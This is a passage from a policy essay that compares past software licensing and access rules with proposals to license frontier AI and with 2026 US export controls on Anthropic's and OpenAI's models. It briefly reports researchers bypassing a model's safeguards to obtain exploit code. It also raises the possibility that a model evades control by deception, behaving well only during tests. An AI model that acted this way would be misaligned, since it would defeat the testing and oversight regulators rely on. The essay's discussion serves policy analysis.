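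Most health apps need no approval, because in 2016 Congress removed software for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a medical device, provided it is unrelated to disease. The FDA has some freedom to decide what counts as wellness. In September 2025 it said that blood pressure devices were not wellness products and needed authorisation. Four months later, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) allowed some wearables to estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes, under conditions such as not guiding treatment. Troutman's *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices* describes this as a change of course. The statute had not changed. ECG analysis remains a medical function.

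### Payment apps

Payment apps are different because state regulators license the company that holds and moves the money. The company doesn't need fresh approval for each new version of its app.

An American company that transfers money between people generally needs a money-transmitter licence from every state where it has customers. In February 2002, Louisiana told PayPal to stop serving the state's residents until it had a licence. Massachusetts became the 49th state to regulate domestic transfers when its new law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Carroll, Grimaldi and Wicker, 2025, *Massachusetts Adopts the Model Money Transmission Modernization Act, Joining 25 Other States*). A payment app that wants to serve the whole country may therefore have to satisfy 49 regulators. Running a transmission business without a required state licence is a federal crime.

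State regulators have tried to make this easier with a common model law. By November 2026, 31 states had enacted it in full or in part, according to the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) page *Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA)* (2026). The model law requires a company to have enough capital, post a bond that can compensate customers, and keep customers' money in safe, liquid investments. The regulator also looks at the experience and character of the people in charge, and can refuse an applicant who falls short. If it doesn't decide within 120 days of the application being complete, the company gets its licence automatically. States don't all follow the text closely, and CSBS acknowledges that examiners apply it in different ways.

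Payment apps are the American case closest to full licensing. States licensed companies that sold money orders and wired cash long before smartphones existed, and they applied the same law to apps because there was the same risk that the company would lose or steal customers' money.

### Europe's ban on prior authorisation

The EU, which critics usually cite as an example of heavy regulation, has a written rule against licensing online services. Article 4 of the e-Commerce Directive, adopted in 2000 and still in force, bars member states from making the starting or running of an online service "subject to prior authorisation", or to any requirement with the same effect. The directive's definitions, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, count rules on authorisation, qualifications and notification among the requirements for taking up such a service. The United States has no general statute like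 this, and American websites are free of licensing mainly because legislators never imposed it.

Article 4 does not affect authorisation schemes that aren't aimed specifically and exclusively at online services, so an online bank still needs a banking licence. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 4 did not prevent Bucharest from requiring a taxi-booking app to get the same authorisation as telephone dispatchers. The article also binds only national governments, so the EU could require a special permit for search engines even though France could not. Doing so would depart from a principle the EU's legislators have kept for a quarter of a century.

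The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning nearly all software and connected devices sold in the EU. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026, but the requirements for the products themselves do not apply until 11 December 2027.

From that date, a manufacturer will have to carry out a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets the Act's requirements, before putting the product on the market. The requirements include, for instance, that the product has no known exploitable vulnerabilities and can receive security updates. Springlex's *Conformity assessment procedures for products with digital elements* (2024), a copy of Article 32, sets out the available procedures. For most products, the manufacturer can do the whole assessment itself.

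Stricter procedures apply to "important" and "critical" products, whose categories the European Commission (2025) has described in an implementing regulation. One group of important products includes operating systems, web browsers, password managers and voice assistants for the home. Their makers can assess the products themselves if they follow an official European standard that covers all the requirements. If they don't, or if no such standard exists yet, they generally need an outside assessor, known as a notified body. For a second group of important products, which includes firewalls, outside assessment is compulsory in most cases.

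A notified body is usually a private company, and it can refuse a certificate only if the product or the maker's processes don't meet the Act's requirements. The Act sets no general deadline for the notified body's decision. No official has to approve the launch, but a browser maker that needs a certificate and can't get one can't lawfully sell its browser. For that company, the certificate is much like a narrow licence, because the notified body has no say over what the browser is for or whether society would be better off without it.

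### China

China licenses consumer software on a large scale. Its government uses approval to control content as well as to prevent physical or financial harm, so China should be considered separately.

A company needs approval from the National Press and Publication Administration before it can publish any video game in mainland China. A provincial office reviews the game first and passes it to the national authority. The grounds for refusal include obscenity and gambling, as well as loosely defined categories such as harm to national unity or social morality.

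Officials can also stop deciding. They approved no games for about nine months in 2018, and again between July 2021 and April 2022, while the government was tightening limits on children's play. Companies could do little but wait. In 2024 the authority approved 1,416 games, 110 of them foreign. The freezes had nothing to do with the merits of any one game. They are the clearest example of how much harm an approval requirement can do when the authority has no effective deadline.

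China has a similar requirement for public AI services. Under interim rules in force since August 2023, if a generative AI service offered to the Chinese public could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company offering it must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

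Officials treat "filing" as approval, although the word suggests registration. They test the service, can tell the company to make changes, and expect it to wait for clearance before a public launch. Baidu, for example, opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public on 31 August 2023, after the government had cleared it. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable. Much of the standard is about political content, though it also covers discrimination and privacy.

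China's Cyberspace Administration had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. These figures suggest that the system doesn't block AI products in general, but they don't show how many companies gave up or how much companies changed their models to be accepted.

### What do the cases share?

The American and European requirements differ mainly in who decides and how long a company may have to wait.

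| Requirement | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | Main grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC certification | Selling a radio transmitter | Recognised certification body | None in the marketing rule | Interference, radiation, national security |
| US encryption review | Exporting certain encryption products | BIS | 30 days, with pauses | National security |
| FDA De Novo classification | Selling a new type of medical software | FDA | 120 days, which it can miss | Safety, effectiveness |
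| Money-transmitter licence | Moving customers' money | Each state | 120 days in the model law | Weak finances, unfit management |
| Cyber Resilience Act (from December 2027) | Selling software or connected devices | Maker or outside assessor | None | Poor cybersecurity |

In each American case, lawmakers or officials identified a particular danger before they required approval: radio interference, bad medical results, lost money, or foreign governments and criminals hiding their messages from US intelligence. The approval covers only the part of the product that creates the danger. A phone maker, for example, needs certification for the transmitter but can install any operating system.

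None of the American requirements has applied to general-purpose software sold within the United States. The encryption rules came closest, since they affected web browsers, but they restricted foreign sales. A narrower version of the critics' claim is therefore correct. Requiring government approval before an American company could release a general-purpose model to Americans would be new for software in the United States, though not in China. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will cover general-purpose software such as operating systems from December 2027, but mostly through self-assessment or private assessors.

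Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that the United States has tended to require approval where there is a specific serious danger, and that AI help with cyberattacks or biological weapons is one. But this danger is harder to measure than those of earlier products. A laboratory can measure a phone's emissions in an afternoon, and a clinical trial can show how often an ECG app misses an irregular heartbeat. A regulator would need a comparable test for dangerous capabilities in a model that people can use for almost anything.

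Encryption is the most instructive precedent because, like frontier AI, it was a general-purpose technology that officials feared a few users might misuse. The U.S. government kept strong encryption products from many foreign users for a while, which left ordinary customers abroad with weaker security, then relaxed its controls as strong encryption spread anyway. Frontier models may not spread as easily, since training one takes far more money and computing power than writing an encryption program like Snuffle did.

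## Would a licence for frontier models go further?

The design of a licence for frontier models would determine how far it went beyond earlier American approvals. Some proposals would make a developer ask permission before it starts training a model, while others would let it launch the model unless an official objected.

### How a licence would work

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, treat licensing as one way to enforce safety standards. The main alternative they consider is a supervisory authority that penalises companies for breaking the standards. Several of the paper's 24 contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which might have to apply for the licences. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a fuller approval scheme, inspired by how American regulators approve drugs and aircraft. A developer would need approval before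 a large training run for a model and again before deploying it for other people to use.

A developer would have to apply for a licence before anyone knew whether its model was dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues therefore define frontier models as those that could have dangerous capabilities, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. They suggest using training compute as an initial test for identifying such models. They exclude narrow systems, even dangerous ones such as a program that searches for toxic compounds, because more targeted rules would suit those better. They accept that their definition is too imprecise for a statute. Any compute threshold would require licences for some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones trained very efficiently.

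A regulator that licenses a model before training has no finished model to test, so it has to judge the company and its plans. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. They would start this early because thieves can steal a model before its release, and a company can use a model internally without ever releasing it. Their precedents come from outside consumer technology. In the United States, for example, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can fly them.

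At the second gate, the developer submits evidence about the model itself. Anderljung and colleagues propose standards that require tests of what the model can do and how well people can control it, with outside experts checking the results. A regulator might approve a model with conditions, for example by letting the developer offer it through its own servers, with filters on dangerous requests, but forbidding the developer to publish the weights.

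A developer that was refused a licence could add safeguards or retrain the model, then apply again. Withdrawing a licence is simple if customers reach the model through the developer's servers, because the developer can switch the model off. If the developer has published the weights, withdrawal stops it from distributing more copies but doesn't remove the copies people already have. A regulator would therefore have good reason to demand stronger evidence before licensing a model whose weights will be published.

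### From Altman's testimony to the MONITOR Act

Licensing got its best-known endorsement in May 2023, when Sam Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an agency that could grant and revoke licences. He also wanted safety standards, including a test of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent audits of compliance. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, favoured a safety review like the FDA's before wide release. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

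Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, published a short framework that September. It proposed an independent body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. A company would need programmes for risk management, pre-release testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit applicants.

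The framework mixes the language of registration and licensing, so it's unclear whether the body could refuse a company that had all the required programmes but a dangerous model. The reference to GPT-4 is also out of date, because a threshold at that level would now cover many cheap and unremarkable models.

Later bills were more specific. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review whether frontier models could help people carry out biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks. Its sponsors introduced it in December 2024, and it lapsed two weeks later when that Congress ended.

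In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill that would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing an advanced model. The bill is milder than their framework because it does not require models to pass the tests before release. They argued that there was still support in both parties for tackling the highest-risk AI, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

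By then, industry support for licensing had weakened. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Biometric Update also reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risk before release. Developers could meet those requirements without needing approval to release a model.

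The Senate draft that Stan describes would restore some of the power of a licence, because a model could be blocked. Its developer could challenge that decision in federal court. John Thune, the majority leader, was negotiating the draft in September 2026 with Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. They had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests.

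The newest proposal is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced on 3 December 2026 as part of an AI safety package. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he promised "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Schiff (2026) had already said in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that an especially promising idea was to place "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks. He wanted the law to require this of every company.

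Monitors like these would have inspection access, but they would be a licensing authority only if a developer needed their consent to train or release a model. Calling the bill an "AI safety package" therefore does not make it a licensing bill.

A simple way to tell the designs apart is to ask what a developer may do while the government has not yet answered.

| Design | Can the developer launch without an answer? | Can the government stop the launch? |
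|---|---|---|
| Licence, as in *Certified Safe* | No | Yes |
| Power to block, as in the September 2026 Senate talks | Probably, but the terms were unsettled | Yes, subject to a court challenge |
| Mandatory CAISI testing with a deadline | Yes, after the deadline | No |

Staff shortages would have opposite effects under mandatory testing and licensing. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that mandatory CAISI testing would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. If it fell behind, developers would launch untested models. Under a licence, a backlog would keep models off the market, including safe ones. Congress could therefore make a licensing law much stricter than it intended by underfunding the agency.

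### Can a regulator set a pass mark?

Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing is technically feasible, because experts have not agreed on what a model should have to demonstrate or how to measure it. For phones, by contrast, the FCC limits the radio energy absorbed by the head or trunk to 1.6 watts per kilogram, averaged over one gram of tissue.

Some tests of frontier models resemble the phone test more closely than critics acknowledge. To find out whether a model will help novices make a particular pathogen, testers can give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each gets. The hazard is known and narrow, though measuring it is expensive and imprecise. According to Stan, Cruz said that the Senate talks concerned catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. A licence that covered only those risks would follow the pattern of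 earlier American approvals.

Judging whether a general-purpose model is safe overall is a different job. The regulator would have to consider everything people might do with the model, including uses nobody has thought of yet, and no finite list of tests can cover that.

Even for a known hazard, a clean test result does not rule out rare failures. Suppose testers try 3,000 times to get forbidden instructions out of a model and fail every time. If the attempts are independent, they can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1 in 1,000, since the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. A million similar attempts by users could still succeed up to about 1,000 times.

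The calculation also rests on the optimistic assumption that users will try the same tricks as the testers. Anderljung and colleagues list the ability to evade human control through deception among the worrying capabilities, and a model with that ability might behave well only during the test.

One reply is to keep the pass mark out of the statute. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July 2026, for doing this. The bill would license independent verification organisations instead of models. These organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework, if properly followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. This makes the law easier to update, but the verifiers would have to decide what "adequately" means instead of Congress.

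Supporters of licensing might also reply that if nobody can show that a very capable model is safe, that is a reason to keep it off the market. The argument is coherent, but a regulator that demanded proof nobody could supply would be imposing a moratorium on the most capable models. Supporters who want that should defend it openly as a moratorium.

For the near future, the objection is much stronger against a general safety licence than against a licence tied to a few named hazards.

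### Who would benefit from a licence?

Many critics suspect that licences would mainly protect the companies that already have them. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman who wrote the Brookings article on AI regulation, makes this argument using broadcast spectrum as an example. His experience running a licensing agency gives his warning some weight, but the analogy is only partly right. Each broadcast licence keeps somebody else out because two television stations can't use the same frequency in the same place, whereas a regulator could license any number of AI models.

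Fixed costs are a better reason for concern. If an application cost $20 million in tests, lawyers and staff time, it would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one. A high threshold would exempt the smaller run, and Anderljung and colleagues also suggest subsidies for smaller organisations.

Neither remedy does much for a well-funded newcomer that is above the threshold and has never dealt with the agency. Established developers know the most about frontier models, so their staff would probably help write the standards. The newcomer might then face tests designed around its rivals' methods.

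Altman's testimony fed the suspicion that OpenAI wanted licensing in order to keep out competitors. His later opposition to licensing is some evidence against this, since a company that expected licensing to protect it would have had reason to keep asking for it. The evidence is weak, though, because the political mood in Washington had also changed.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, worries instead that licensing could turn into box-ticking. A company would complete the required documents and receive official approval for a model that nobody had examined properly.

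The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator could easily become just as dependent on the companies it supervises, because they employ so many of the people who understand the models.

Disclosure rules and audits can become box-ticking just as licensing can, but a licensing authority can resist this in a way other regulators can't, by withholding its decision until the company answers its questions. The company loses sales in the meantime. Drug makers pay for large clinical trials because they can't sell the drug without them. The risk of box-ticking is therefore a stronger argument for hiring expert staff than for giving the regulator less power.

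### Models that change after approval

A regulator approves the version of a model that it tested, but developers usually soon retrain the model, adjust its safeguards or connect it to new tools. Users also discover abilities that the developer had missed.

If every change needed approval, a developer that updated its model every two weeks would have the next version ready before a 30-day review of the current one had finished. The delay could also do harm, because some updates fix security flaws. If no change needed approval, the model in use would soon differ from the one that was licensed.

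Earlier regulators let companies make some software changes without a new review. American encryption rules exempt many patches and upgrades, and the FDA can approve planned changes in advance. An AI regulator could similarly allow routine fixes but require a new review if a developer gave a model much more training or weakened its safeguards.

The hard part is deciding which changes to a model are important. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the bill would count the computation used in both the original training run and later substantial modifications towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. That would cover a large retraining. But a developer can remove a model's safeguards with very little computation, so a licence would also need a trigger based on what the changed model can do.

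Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards under which developers would repeat the risk assessment after learning something significant about a released model's capabilities, and update its safeguards to match. This makes sense, but it relies on developers to look for problems and report them. A licensing authority would need to keep testing models after release, as well as reviewing applications.

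### Stricter than earlier approvals?

A licence to deploy would come at the same stage as the FDA's approval of medical software, when the company has finished the product and must wait for a decision. A licence to train would apply earlier than almost any approval that consumer technology has faced. The closest parallel is the FDA's requirement that a company get permission before testing a device on patients if the device could seriously harm them. That rule protects the people in the trial, whereas a training licence would protect the public from a model that might never be released.

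A frontier licence would also be unusually intrusive, because it would cover more at once than any earlier American approval for consumer technology. The FCC, the FDA and state payment regulators each examine only one aspect of a product or company. Under the designs in *Frontier AI Regulation* and *Certified Safe*, a regulator could examine both the company and the product, from the developer's security before training to the finished model's general abilities.

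A licence would not necessarily go further than earlier regulation in the discretion it gave officials. A law that told them to approve only "safe" models would give them more discretion than the FCC has when it tests phones for interference. But the old munitions controls on encryption also gave officials a great deal of discretion, with little scope for judicial review. The Senate draft's right to go to federal court would improve on that. A licence with published tests, a deadline and written reasons would limit officials' discretion further.

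Such a licence might be more predictable than the government's recent treatment of frontier models, because under a well-drafted licensing law a developer would at least know what it had to prove and where to appeal. In August 2026 five Democratic senators, including Schiff, wrote to the Trump administration about its handling of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes the administration's standards for judging national security risk as "opaque".

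## How do limits on who may use a model compare with earlier limits on digital products?

In the summer of 2026 the US government limited who could use new models from two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Governments had already restricted who could use other digital products. A US law required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose its American users, Britain and Australia restrict children's access to parts of the internet, and payment apps must turn away customers they can't identify.

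### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether its model was a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency would decide. If it was, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners" that would get the model early.

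In the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. Public release could come later, and the order doesn't limit the length of the partners' head start. According to an R Street Institute commentary, Trump dropped an earlier plan for a 90-day window after industry leaders argued that it would slow American developers relative to China.

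The order's denial of any licensing requirement is narrow. Section 3(c) prevents officials from treating section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing, but it doesn't forbid them to require a licence under another law, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. Section 5 also rules out any right enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue the government for violating section 3(c). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of its existing powers.

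### The export controls on Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government sent the company a letter on 12 June ordering it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

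Anthropic said the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) cites David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, who described the government's case as being that the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, which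 makes the claim easier for others to check.

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The company had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

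None of those changes concerned nationality. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that it was still unclear how Anthropic had answered the department's concern about foreign users. Nationality was a poor test for a problem with the safeguards. If Anthropic had been able to apply the letter exactly as written, it would have shut out a nurse in Canada and let an American criminal keep using the model.

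### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately and without public consultation. As Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but it had never used one this broadly.

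Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter. He said a letter did not require such a review. Ordinary applications for export licences do go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026).

It is doubtful that the law covers what the department did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the department cited a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to all foreigners. Fable's users send prompts and get replies but never receive the model itself, and BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Its rule on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though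 engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But reverse-engineering object code is similar, and BIS did not think that risk justified controlling object code in the same way.

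Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. The export rules cover "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify. Still, he notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote access, so the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

No court settled the question. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. The company dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane.

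Legion's case would have been hard to win even if the controls had lasted. Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that officials exceeded their legal powers. BIS has an internal appeal, but the under secretary who runs the bureau decides it.

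### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies on 26 June. Altman had told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

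OpenAI said in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that it had agreed because this looked like the quickest way to a general launch. It objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

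The White House finished the voluntary framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, so what outsiders know comes mostly from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), from 4 August, describes secure storage for the models, detailed logs of who gets access to them, and a review by officials from several parts of the administration instead of a single agency.

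The White House's AI vetting plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, whose weights anyone can download, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The exemption has a practical basis, since a developer can't choose who uses weights it has published, but it means the plan wouldn't cover the models that are hardest to withdraw.

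*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had left most open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework's text published. The framework was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic matters that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covered and whether developers could share those models with foreign governments.

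### Has Washington created a licence?

Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article on the subject, calls the result a de facto licensing system, though he concedes that no single step created it. He argues that the controls on Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer, so OpenAI had good reason to agree when the White House made a request of it two weeks later. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of explicit authority from Congress.

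The White House denies that it approves releases. When a source told Axios in July that OpenAI had received a "green light", an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies" and that testing and meetings with government experts were voluntary, according to an Axios *Scoop* (2026) on the GPT-5.6 launch.

Other officials have made it hard to believe that the process is voluntary. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in June that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

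An actual licence requirement applied to foreign users of Fable and Mythos between 12 and 30 June. OpenAI could lawfully have launched GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June, but it would have risked a letter like the one Anthropic received. Conner is therefore right about how the government behaved in June. His claim that a lasting system exists is harder to test, because it depends on how officials use a framework that nobody outside the process can read.

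The controls went against the spirit of the executive order, and Conner also calls them a "stark contradiction" of it, but they did not break its terms, because section 5 left the department's export powers intact. Officials can therefore keep the order's promise and still stop a launch, which makes the promise less valuable to developers.

### TikTok

The nearest American precedent for removing a popular digital product on security grounds is the TikTok law that Congress passed in April 2024, which is still in force. Under the law, app stores and hosting companies may not distribute or support TikTok in the United States while its Chinese owner, ByteDance, controls it. The law gave ByteDance 270 days to sell. The restriction depends on who owns the app, and when it applies, every American loses access. The president can add other apps controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but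 must first give public notice and report to Congress.

TikTok had time to go to court before the deadline. Challenges to the law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled against the company in December 2024. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025, two days before it took effect. The justices accepted that Congress could act to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users.

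TikTok went offline for less than a day. On 20 January President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law, and he then postponed enforcement several more times. Congress had allowed only one extension of up to 90 days, and only if a sale was well under way. In January 2026 ByteDance moved the American business into a joint venture in which it kept just under 20%. So the president largely decided the outcome, even though the law had clear criteria and a working appeal, because nobody made him enforce it.

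Trump had tried to act without Congress in 2020, when he used emergency powers to ban TikTok and another Chinese app, WeChat. Federal judges blocked both bans before they took full effect, in WeChat's case at the request of its users. WeChat's users had time to go to court because officials had announced the bans in advance, a chance that users of Fable did not have.

BIS itself handled a similar case with more care in June 2024, when it banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software to Americans. It heard the company's objections first and published its reasons. It also let Kaspersky keep updating existing customers' software until the end of September, to give those customers time to find a replacement.

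These cases show that the US government had removed, or tried to remove, consumer software from the whole American market before 2026. But the targets were foreign companies, and officials worried about who controlled the software. With Fable, officials stopped an American company from serving its customers because of what those customers might do with the product. The old encryption rules are closer to the Fable case in that respect, but they applied only to exports.

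### Age checks in Britain and Australia

Age is a much more common test than nationality. Since July 2025, services covered by the UK's Online Safety Act have had to use "highly effective" age checks if they allow pornography or material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The checks are meant to keep under-18s away from that material, so a teenager can often still use the rest of the service. Ofcom's list of acceptable methods includes matching a face to a photo ID, estimating age from a selfie, and checking a credit card.

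Adults who refuse the check lose access too. Services must have a complaints procedure for users wrongly identified as children. A company can appeal an Ofcom penalty to the Upper Tribunal, a specialist court.

Australia goes further by requiring large social networks, since 10 December 2025, to take "reasonable steps" to stop anyone under 16 from having an account, even with a parent's permission. Platforms can't make government ID the only way for users to prove their age. The online safety regulator must ask a court to impose a fine. Reddit and a campaign group working with two teenagers challenged the law in the High Court, Australia's highest court.

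In both countries, lawmakers debated the rule in public and companies had many months to prepare. The phrases "reasonable steps" and "highly effective" are vague enough to give regulators discretion over how a company checks ages. But they don't let a regulator decide which adults may use a product, whereas the US government's role in the GPT-5.6 preview extended to individual customers.

### Identity checks in payment apps

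Federal rules against money laundering require American payment companies to know who their customers are. Banks must collect a name, address, date of birth and identification number from anyone who opens an account, and payment apps generally ask for much the same. A person without suitable documents may be unable to use an app fully, or at all.

Payment companies must also refuse service to people on the Treasury's public sanctions list. Someone on the list can ask the Treasury to remove them and can sue in federal court if it refuses. A customer who fails an app's identity check has fewer options and usually has to dispute the result with the company.

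Checks like these might have made the June controls less disruptive. If Anthropic had known its users' nationalities, it could have kept Fable running for Americans. But it would have needed proof of citizenship or residence from hundreds of millions of people, most of whom only wanted help with an email or some code. That would be much more intrusive than the same demand from a payment app, which already holds its customers' money and has other reasons to identify them.

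### Discretion, appeals and numbers

| Limit and status | Who loses access | Test | Are the criteria public? | Route to a court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on Fable and Mythos (lifted) | Foreigners; in practice, everybody | Nationality | No | Narrow |
| GPT-5.6 preview (voluntary, ended) | All but about 20 companies | Selection as a trusted partner | No | No formal order to challenge |
| TikTok law (in force) | All Americans, unless the owner sells | Ownership | Yes | Federal appeals court |
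| UK age checks (in force) | Under-18s, from some content | Age | Yes | Upper Tribunal, for companies |
| Australian minimum age (in force) | Under-16s, from accounts | Age | Yes | Courts decide fines |
| US payment apps (in force) | Unidentified or sanctioned people | Identity | Mostly | Federal court, for sanctioned people |

The two limits on AI models gave officials far more discretion than the other four limits did. Under those four, a company can read the rule, work out whether it complies and prepare before the rule takes effect. Anthropic had to stop serving customers within hours and then negotiate to find out what would satisfy the government. Secrecy can be justified for the details of a hacking technique, since publishing them would help attackers, but it is harder to justify for the standard a developer must meet or the procedure for an appeal.

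The shutdown also affected a very large number of people, though only briefly. Anthropic described Fable as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If that means at least 200 million, users lost at least 3.8 billion person-days of access. TikTok users lost at most 170 million person-days when the app went offline for a day. Australia's government said in January 2026 that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. At that number, the lost access would take more than two years to reach the Fable total.

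That comparison exaggerates the harm, because many people with access to Fable may not have tried it in its first three days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. A 14-year-old in Australia faces up to two years without an account on any large social network, which is probably a bigger loss to her than losing one of several chatbots for 19 days was to most adults.

The American limits of June 2026 gave officials more discretion, and the people affected less right of appeal, than modern restrictions on consumer products do, and the critics' complaint about access requirements is well founded. But the complaint applies to what the executive branch did under an old export law, not to the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, which do not restrict who may use a model.

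## How much could regulators and researchers inspect?

The critics' claim about inspection access, the other kind of access requirement, is wrong in Europe. EU officials can already enter a social network's offices and demand access to its algorithms, and the AI Act lets them inspect a frontier model about as closely. American platforms face much less inspection at home. The draft SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House of Representatives published in December 2026, would allow more inspection than platform law does in either the EU or the United States.

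### Six depths of access

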